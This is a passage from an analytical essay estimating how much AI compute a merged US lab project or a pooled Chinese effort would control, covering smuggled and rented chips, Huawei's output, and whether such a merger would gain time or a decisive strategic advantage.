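| Share left after security work | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Share left after losses from mixed chips | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| **Usable after a lab merger (million H100e)** | **1.7** | **2.7** | **5.5** |
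| Share of the world's running compute | 11% | 17% | 35% |
| **Usable after a fleet merger (million H100e)** | **2.1** | **4.5** | **10.2** |
| Share of the world's running compute | 13% | 28% | 64% |

For a lab merger, the middle column multiplies 6.1 million H100e by 58%, 85% and 90%. For a fleet merger, it adds a third of the other 6.9 million H100e to the labs' research compute before multiplying by 85% and 90%. The low and high columns are fairly extreme because they use the unfavorable and favorable values, respectively, on every line. The high column is especially unlikely in the first year because a project without customers would have to secure almost all its sites at once.

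These percentages aren't comparable to another lab's or country's total compute, because rivals also need compute to serve customers. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 was 0.87 million H100e, or about 5% of the world's running compute. Under the middle estimates, a merged project would have about three times that amount after a lab merger and five times after a fleet merger.

Whether the project keeps serving the labs' customers matters more than any of the technical limits. With the middle values for security and mixed chips, cutting off those customers would raise usable compute after a lab merger from 2.7 million to 4.7 million H100e. That increase is slightly larger than the project would get by keeping the customers and taking a third of the rest of the US fleet.

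The labs' compute has grown since then and is projected to be 19.5 million H100e at the end of 2026. If the middle percentages still hold, merging the labs now would leave about 8.7 million H100e usable for research, or 22% of the world's running compute. Anthropic's shift toward research in 2026 would raise that figure slightly, unless OpenAI has shifted away from research.

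## How much would China have if it pooled its compute?

At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100e inside its borders, or roughly 10% of the world's AI compute. If the government had pooled the chips of many Chinese owners for one AI project, that project would have had about as much compute as OpenAI. Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, mainly because they include different chips.

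### Why estimates run from 5% to 15%

The lowest estimate is Epoch AI's, which gives Chinese companies just over 5% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025. It counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that companies in mainland China bought openly, but not chips from smaller Chinese designers, smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count all of these. The table uses its figures, except for smuggled chips, where it uses a later estimate by Epoch AI. The last column shows the running total as a share of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

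| Source of China's compute, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Cumulative share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 0.46 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 0.70 | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 0.20 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 10% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 | 15% |

Epoch AI's 5% figure roughly matches the first two rows. Epoch AI also estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China, which matches the first four rows. This second match makes sense because import records can include smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

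ChinaTalk puts the total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated how much compute China's AI companies need and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

China's share looks larger when measured by power than by speed. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which each draw more than half as much power as an H100 but together supply only 224,000 H100e. The chips in the first two rows are rated at about 1.6 gigawatts in total, assuming Huawei's Ascend 910C draws about 800 watts. If the world's chips average 700 watts per H100e, as the H100 does, China has about 11% of the world total by power.

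Some older estimates put China at 15% without counting rented capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025), for example, cites Epoch AI for shares of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. The figure for China seems to come from an earlier Epoch AI dataset of large AI supercomputers, which covered only a fraction of the world's chips. China's share has also fallen since then, because US companies have been buying much faster. The match between the older figure and the 15% in the table is therefore a coincidence.

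### China's official count

The Chinese government publishes its own total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI compute. The National Data Administration counted 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1,590 quintillion operations per second.

Tao reports that the official figures use 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 0.99 quadrillion such operations per second, so one EFLOPS is about 1,000 H100s, and 1,590 EFLOPS is about 1.6 million H100e. This is 10% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide at the time and somewhat less than the 2 million in the table's first four rows. However, some of those 2 million were probably still awaiting installation, and owners may not have declared smuggled chips.

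The research firm IDC had forecast a much lower figure than the official count, 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. That is about 1 million H100e, which would have supported Epoch AI's figure of 5%.

The higher number is somewhat doubtful, though. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives the industry ministry's count as 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. That implies 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, so reaching 1,590 by December would have taken 51% growth in one quarter. The count has since grown 16% to 19% a quarter, judging by the figures of 1,882 EFLOPS for March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,185 for June (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026).

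The two agencies may count differently. If China's compute grew only 18% in the last quarter of 2025, the year-end total would have been about 1,240 EFLOPS, or 8% of the world's running compute. The latest count, 2,592 EFLOPS, equals 2.6 million H100e, which is also about 8% of the roughly 31 million that were probably running worldwide in September 2026. The official data therefore supports a share of 8% to 10%.

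### Smuggled chips

The table's figure of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses two methods to estimate it and gives a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate of the compute smuggled into China starts with indictments and news investigations, which together describe almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. About half of that comes from a single case, in which US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI reduces the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gives about 530,000 H100e.

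The other method starts with the dealers in China's gray market. Reporters have found dozens of them, some selling 200 or 300 chips at a time. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by the likely sales per dealer, and adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, gives about 700,000 H100e.

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI bases it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk arrives at a lower estimate, 452,000 H100e, mostly because it assumes that fewer of the chips were from Nvidia's fast Blackwell generation.

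China could probably include smuggled chips in a pool, since selling them isn't illegal there and their owners have little to fear from the government. But the chips would be awkward to use, because many belong to small buyers and Nvidia won't repair them.

### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips that the United States wouldn't let them import. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to 1.03 million H100e this way (range 0.6 to 1.8 million). It counted known projects and added an allowance for unreported ones. The largest known project is probably an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ChinaTalk asked the four major US cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

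Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top figure is an upper limit on what could be available after US labs have rented their share. It can't be close to the truth, because all US owners had only about 6.9 million H100e running beyond what the five frontier labs were using.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. That seems wrong, since the engineers directing a run don't need to be near the chips. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which is more plausible.

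The US government targeted this arrangement with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, so Chinese companies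 would need more than 1,300 separate sites to rent 1 million H100e without exceeding the threshold at any of them.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule could cut off their supply of new chips, but they can keep using the ones they have. An operator that wants to expand will probably drop its Chinese customers if it can't get a license, but one that already has enough chips might keep those customers. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how many licenses the government grants.

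The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. This should make smuggling harder too.

Rented capacity doesn't belong in a pooled total because foreign companies own most of the chips, and the US government could press them to cut off a Chinese national project as soon as it learned of one. Without the rented chips, China has about 10% of the world's AI compute.

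### AI 2027's central zone and China's real network

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government nationalizes AI research in mid-2026 and builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. About half of the country's AI compute goes to a group led by its best AI company, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. Directing new chips is easier than pooling existing ones, as it would be for a US project.

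China's actual policy is to connect data centers in their existing locations. By June 2026 it had built more than 70 high-speed links between its computing hubs and major regions, and it had approved 17 regional nodes for sharing capacity. Officials talk about "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" where small businesses could rent computing capacity. This would help a company find spare chips but wouldn't concentrate them on one frontier model.

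The network also reaches only a small part of the country's compute. At the end of 2025, a trial platform could monitor 857 EFLOPS but schedule work on only 96, according to Gao's Xinhua report *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025). By September 2026, the national computing platform had brought together 362 EFLOPS, or 14% of the official total, according to People's Daily Online's *La capacité de calcul dédiée à l'IA en Chine bondit* (2026). These may be different platforms, so the increase is uncertain. Even if a single project could use all 362 EFLOPS, it would have only about 1% of the world's running compute.

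Much of the rest belongs to companies. Epoch AI's "China" category isn't limited to government-owned compute, and it has no breakdown by company. Large internet firms such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent need chips for their own models and customers, just as Google and Meta do.

The government has more direct control over state-owned companies. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who heads the agency that supervises the largest of them, told them to become key providers of AI computing, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, says it has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers. Most of that capacity is probably not running yet, since 7 gigawatts of Huawei's current chips would provide more computing power than the official total for the whole country.

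Some state-backed data centers could take on more work. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, reports that utilization varies widely between AI data centers and needs to improve especially at those built by local governments and state investment platforms. But it says that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, and that smaller centers are suitable for running models or training small ones. China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 chips in September 2026, so much of the idle capacity may be at sites that couldn't train a frontier model.

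Chinese data centers also use a wide mix of chips. Besides Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, ChinaTalk lists nine domestic designers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, and each designer's chips need their own software work. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) names mixed hardware, slow networks and mismatches between supply and demand as growing constraints on the industry. A merged US project would have chips from about four designers, so China would probably lose more of its compute to these problems.

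### How far Horinger is from a central zone

The size of one of China's largest AI data centers gives a sense of how much China would have to build to create a real central zone. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI inferred these figures from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. For example, the blur of spinning fans on one building's cooling towers was part of its evidence that the building was operating.

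In November, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The share is closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, the figure Epoch AI gives elsewhere. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic is about eight times the size of Horinger.

Power isn't limiting Horinger, but the site gets only about 480 H100e from each megawatt, compared with 890 for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. At Horinger's ratio, putting 2 million H100e in one place would take about 4.2 gigawatts, more than twice what OpenAI was using across all its sites. China could probably build that much, but it would take years. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028, though one unconfirmed report says the campus could eventually grow to 50 buildings.

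A Chinese project would therefore have to work across many sites for now, and its largest training runs would probably be much smaller than those possible at Colossus 2.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

China's future share depends largely on Huawei, which overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the country's main source of AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips amount to 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Using the high end of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises the figure to only 6%.

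Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as fast. Its newest model, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. US export controls keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area.

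The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI traces Huawei's 2026 output to four sources of memory:

- About 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity.
- About 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in during 2025.
- About 240,000 use new Chinese HBM.
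- About 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

Chinese HBM supports less than a sixth of this year's chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, because China's memory production is growing fast but Nvidia is getting more computation out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China produced for it in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

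The US think tank CFR claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, where a 25-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output. But in both analyses, Huawei stays far behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade.

### The case that China catches up

A Huawei executive disagreed in August 2025, arguing that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

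China may have more capacity to serve users than its 10% share implies, though Huawei's less mature software counts against this. Huawei makes up for slow chips by linking more of them, and its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. H100e ratings also leave out memory speed, on which China's chips compare better. If the top Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Nvidia's H20 also runs models better than its rating suggests.

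These advantages don't address the shortage of chips. The Chinese government's plans don't imply that it will catch up soon, either. Its target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 9.9 million H100e, which requires growth of only about 37% a year. On present trends, 9.9 million H100e would be a tenth of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2027, three years earlier. The target may be deliberately modest, since the official count grew by 146% last year. But the planned budget of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) for all information infrastructure through 2030 is less than the largest US technology companies expected to spend on computing in 2026 alone.

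Imports could increase China's compute faster than domestic production. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 to China, but regulators had left the orders unresolved when ChinaTalk made its count. CFR estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so 3 million of them would more than double the 2 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025.

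The argument that China could catch up is stronger for the 2030s. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which could partly make up for SMIC's older technology, but it won't do this in its AI chips until 2030.

### A pooled China and OpenAI

If China had pooled every chip within its borders at the end of 2025, it would have had 1.6 million H100e by the official count or 2 million by the count of chips sold, compared with the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using. China's share of the world's AI compute was about 10%, but it could have been as low as 6% or as high as 16%, mainly because of uncertainty about smuggling.

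Full pooling is unlikely because Chinese companies also have customers to serve. If the government had gathered half of the country's compute, as it does at first in AI 2027, the project would have had about 5% of the world's total. That is less than Anthropic's 7% and close to what Meta's lab or SpaceXAI was using.

OpenAI has probably pulled well ahead since then. If China's official count keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach about 3.1 million H100e at the end of 2026, or 8% of the world's running compute. OpenAI is on course for about 7 million by then, and Anthropic for 4.8 million. China would match OpenAI only if the official count missed almost 4 million H100e, more than twice the high end of Epoch AI's estimate for all compute smuggled into China through 2025.

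## How much time would a merger gain, and would the share last?

If the five US labs had merged at the end of 2025, the project would have had as much compute as OpenAI would have reached about 11 months later at its recent growth rate. The gain in research would have been smaller, perhaps four months over the following year, because research probably doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. If the project had then bought only a tenth of the world's new chips, its share of the world's compute would have halved within a year.

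### Eleven months of compute growth

A merger multiplies the leading lab's compute once, but that compute was growing anyway. One way to measure the gain is to ask how long the lab would have taken to reach the same size alone. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate it would be 4^t times as large after t years, and a merger of the five labs would have made it 3.5 times as large at once. Setting 4^t equal to 3.5 gives:

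t = ln 3.5 / ln 4 = 1.25 / 1.39 = 0.90 years, or about 11 months

Berg and Ho estimated that merging would gain about a year, which fits this calculation because they assumed a multiple of four to five. The table applies the formula to the mergers discussed earlier. The last column shows the results if the leading lab's compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI compute did in the year to mid-2026.

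| Merger | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Months gained, fourfold growth | Months gained, 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs, end of 2025 | 3.5 | 11 | 16 |
| Five labs plus all of Google's and Meta's chips, end of 2025 | 4.6–5.0 | 13–14 | 19–20 |
| All chips with US owners, end of 2025 | 7.5 | 17 | 25 |
| Five labs, end of 2026 | 2.8 | 9 | 13 |
| All chips with US owners, end of 2026 | 4.5 | 13 | 19 |

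Counting only research compute changes the result little. The middle estimate is that a lab merger could use 2.7 million H100e for research. That is 3.1 times what OpenAI was using and would gain about 10 months.

A merger gains more time when compute is growing slowly, because a lab would need longer to reach the same size alone. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which implies a modest slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts, for example, would mean OpenAI's power grows 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep improving as they have, its compute would then grow about 3.3-fold a year, and a 3.5-fold gain from a merger would save nearly 13 months.

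The largest labs may concentrate the world's compute without any merger. In Epoch AI's example, two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips.

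### How a share changes in a growing stock

The same growth would quickly dilute the project's share. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 1 unit today and the project holds a share s of it. A year later the stock has grown by a factor g, so g − 1 units are new. If the project gets a fraction f of those new chips, its new share is:

(s + f(g − 1)) / g

The world's compute roughly tripled in 2025, so this estimate uses g = 3 and starts from the merged labs' 38% share. If the project buys 10% of new chips, it ends the year with (0.38 + 0.10 × 2) / 3, or 19% of the world's compute. If it buys 70%, it ends with 59%. Li's more recent growth factor of 2.6 gives similar results.

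| Fraction of new chips the project gets | Share after one year, g = 3 | Share after one year, g = 2.6 | Share after two years, g = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% | 21% | 14% |
| 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 45% | 48% |
| 70% | 59% | 58% | 65% |

The share moves toward f, and the gap shrinks by a factor of g each year. After two years of 2.6-fold annual growth, about 15% of the original gap is left. The formula ignores chips that break or are retired. Including those losses would make the original stock matter even less.

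Control of new supply therefore matters more than seizing existing chips. One project could take every US-owned chip, 80% of the world's total, but get only 10% of new production. If the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, a second project that started with only OpenAI's 11% but got 70% of new production would overtake the first in less than ten months. The second project would also take far fewer chips away from existing customers.

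The opposite would be true if a war over Taiwan stopped chip production. With g then close to 1, seizing installed chips would be nearly the only way to gain compute.

### Who gets the new chips

On the projection for 2026, the five labs get 58% of the worldwide increase in running compute (13.4 million of about 23 million H100e). If OpenAI and Anthropic only triple their compute, the labs get about 45%. A project that inherited the labs' contracts and could keep paying for them would probably hold its share without taking anyone else's chips. If it cut off the labs' customers, it would need public money to keep up with private buyers.

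A fleet merger would depend even more on contracts for future supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. These agreements cover computing infrastructure, inventory and energy. A government that took Google's existing chips but let Google keep what it has on order would soon face a strong competitor.

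Priority orders could also get the project new chips from Nvidia ahead of other customers, but they would do much less to increase the total supply, since most of those chips come from Taiwan.

### Public money against private spending

Apollo's peak spending, scaled to today's economy, would be $244 billion a year, about a third of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. Fitzgerald puts their combined guidance at $720–740 billion, as of late October. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion.

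The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. At that rate, they spend an Apollo-scale annual budget in three and a half months, and the Manhattan Project's equivalent, $122 billion, in less than two.

Other totals differ mainly in which companies they include. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extends a trend of 70% annual growth to get $770 billion for 2026, a total that includes Oracle. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce of $957 billion for nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese.

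These sums include spending on things other than AI chips. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centers rather than servers and networking, and Amazon also spends on its retail business. But Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out that the hyperscaler figures leave out private companies and firms in Asia. $1 trillion is a reasonable round estimate of worldwide AI investment this year.

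Suppose the government adds $244 billion to that trillion and chip supply can't increase within the year. Prices would rise by about a quarter, and the government would get about 20% of the new chips. If it started with no compute, it would have about 12% of the world's compute after a year.

The extra $244 billion would have a larger effect if the labs merged. If the merged labs were already buying half of all new chips, it would raise that fraction to 60%. A project that started with 38% of the world's compute would then have 51% after a year instead of 45%. That gain is meaningful, but most of the project's share would come from the merger and the labs' own purchases.

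The benefit of a fixed budget will also shrink if private spending keeps growing. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from the nine companies it tracks.

### Expanding supply

Spending $244 billion to outbid other buyers would mostly move chips from them to the project. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. Customers who lost their chips to the government would therefore have trouble replacing them.

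Paying for additional production would leave other buyers better off, but it is slow. Epoch AI estimates how long different investments take:

| Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Upgrading an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

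If Congress funded a new factory at the start of 2027, it would probably not produce chips until 2031 or 2032. It might also relieve the wrong shortage. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

A determined government could shorten some of these lead times, for example through what Epoch AI calls an "AI Manhattan Project". Epoch AI also notes that xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days. Builders can also apply for permits before they have funding. Even so, Epoch AI expected each tenfold increase in compute to add roughly a year to lead times, and it predicted that growth would slow soon. Quarterly chip sales have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, so that slowdown has been hard to see.

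It isn't clear that a shortage of money is holding back production. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to build $50 billion of infrastructure, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have lent almost all of the $50 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion for data centers.

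Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, made the loans safer by promising to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the part without Broadcom's support. A federal guarantee could also lower the interest rate, but saving 2.75 percentage points on $30 billion is only about $0.8 billion a year. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because lenders to the supported part also get repaid first, which lowers their rate too.

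Microsoft's results suggest that it is short of capacity rather than money. It cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Investors may lose patience, though. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past 12 months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, losing $500 billion in market value. If worldwide AI investment dropped from $1 trillion to $500 billion, an Apollo-scale budget would be about a third of all spending rather than a fifth. Public money would therefore be most useful in a slump, when it could also keep suppliers from canceling expansions.

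### From compute to research speed

A project with 3.5 times as much compute wouldn't do research 3.5 times as fast. Researchers usually run the most promising experiments first, so additional ones tend to be less valuable. Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, and a 100-day training run takes 100 days however many others run at the same time. People still have to think of experiments and work out what the results mean. A merger would bring in more researchers too, but some of them would have the same ideas.

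In a simple model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling compute makes research only about 1.41 times as fast, and multiplying compute by 3.5 makes it about 1.87 times as fast.

The right exponent is very uncertain, because labs that have more compute usually also have more staff, money and data. Comparing the leading labs doesn't help much. Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so an exponent of 0.5 implies that its research would run at 82% of OpenAI's speed. Differences in management or luck could easily hide a gap that small.

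The contrast is bigger for developers of open-weight models, many of which, such as Z.ai, have far less compute than OpenAI. Their best models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would make 1.2 months of the leader's progress if speed were proportional to compute, or 3.8 months if it were proportional to the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5). Either way, the lab would fall at least eight months further behind each year, but the gap between open and closed models has widened only slightly since October 2025.

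Compute probably matters more to a merged project at the frontier than the small gap suggests. A developer that is behind can read published research, train on the outputs of a rival's model and skip approaches that others have already found useless, while a merged project at the frontier would have nobody to copy. The small gap might still mean that compute matters less than the model assumes.

The exponent may also be rising as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. When chips can run AI researchers as well as experiments, a shortage of people limits research less. Experiments would still take time, so returns would still diminish.

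The table shows the time a merger would save with different exponents, assuming OpenAI's compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. The merged project starts with 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI and increases it 2.6-fold a year, which keeps its share of the world's compute constant.

| Exponent | Research speed at the start, relative to OpenAI | Months saved on OpenAI's next year of research | Months saved on its next two years |
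|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 6 | 7 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the project would finish OpenAI's next year of research in just under eight months. The saving is less than 11 months even when speed is proportional to compute, because the merger puts the project 11 months ahead in chips, but it still starts with the best lab's existing models and methods and has to build its lead from there. At the end of 2026, when the multiple is only 2.8, the project would save about three months on a year of research with the same exponent of 0.5.

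A messy merger could easily delay research by that much. If reorganizing the labs stopped research for six months, the project would still be behind an unmerged OpenAI after a year. With an exponent of 0.5, the project would start out faster than OpenAI unless poor organization permanently reduced its research output by more than 47%.

### What one project would gain and lose

These calculations compare the project with OpenAI alone. A merger would not give the United States as a whole any more chips, but the country would benefit because the labs would stop repeating each other's work. Each lab now trains its own frontier models and keeps many of its results secret, so several may use compute on the same dead end. A merged project would need to explore it only once, and could combine one lab's training method with another's data.

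Some of that repetition is useful, however, because separate labs try different approaches, and a single project might drop one that would have worked. Fusion research is a disputed precedent. Governments concentrated their funding on tokamaks, which are large doughnut-shaped reactors, and some critics think this left better designs underfunded. Others blame fusion's slow progress on magnets and materials that weren't good enough until recently.

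The Manhattan Project offers little evidence about this trade-off because it greatly expanded a small effort, while AI already has several well-funded ones. A merged project would need to be run about as well as the best of them, but government oversight would probably add meetings and approvals to thousands of small decisions about hiring, experiments and software. The loss of competition would weaken the pressure to fix such problems.

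Competition can make labs rush safety work, but it also gives them reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Rival teams within a merged project might still race each other.

China's response could cancel much of the US gain. Suppose China's leading developer uses a fifth of the country's compute, and a US merger prompts the Chinese government to gather half of the country's compute for one project, as in AI 2027. The leading Chinese project would then have 2.5 times as much compute as before, close to the 2.8-fold gain from merging the US labs now. The United States would still have far more compute, but the ratio between the two countries' leading projects would hardly change. China might also pool its chips faster than the United States.

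It would also have more reason to steal the project's models or disrupt its supply of chips, for example by blockading Taiwan. A successful theft could erase months of US progress in a day, and a very large project would still have many employees and buildings to guard.

A larger US lead would leave the project more time for safety work. But if officials had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it politically hard to slow down.

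A merger would also concentrate power. Today a company that dislikes OpenAI's prices or terms can buy from Anthropic or Google, and researchers at one lab have the skill and incentive to expose problems at another. After a merger, customers and the public would depend on rules requiring the project to share its models and accept outside checks. Those rules would be a weaker safeguard than competitors because officials could later relax them.

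This is a strong argument against a full merger, because the expected gain is only a few months and China's response might cancel it. A more limited project could train the most expensive models and test them for safety, then let several companies adapt and sell them. This would avoid much of the duplicate training and keep some competition, though the companies would still depend on the project for every new model.

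## Would a merged project hold a decisive share?

A merger of the five US labs would probably not have held a decisive share of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025 it would have had 38%, which is less than everyone else combined but about six times as much as half of China's chips. A fleet merger, with about 80%, would easily exceed both. But no one seems to have published a derivation of what share would be decisive, and judging by the arguments that come closest, the size of the share probably matters less than what its holder can do with it.

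### The definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project could build the best models and win most of the world's AI business but still fall far short of this standard because it couldn't make China do anything.

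Bostrom's definition concerns ability, so a project could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, also requires that the holder might plausibly use it. In the early Cold War, when only the United States could carry out an atomic attack, some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths it would cause. Whether the United States had a decisive advantage in those years depends on the definition.

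Neither definition includes compute. To get from a share of chips to world domination, one has to assume that the chips produce better AI, that the AI produces weapons or wealth, and that rivals can't copy the AI or strike back in time.

### Thresholds that writers have proposed

The best argument for a 50% threshold concerns economic output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) assumes that once AI can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so larger economies grow faster. If a country's output starts at Y₀, then after time t it is:

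Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The constant k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 2.5-fold, so the larger has 86% of world output.

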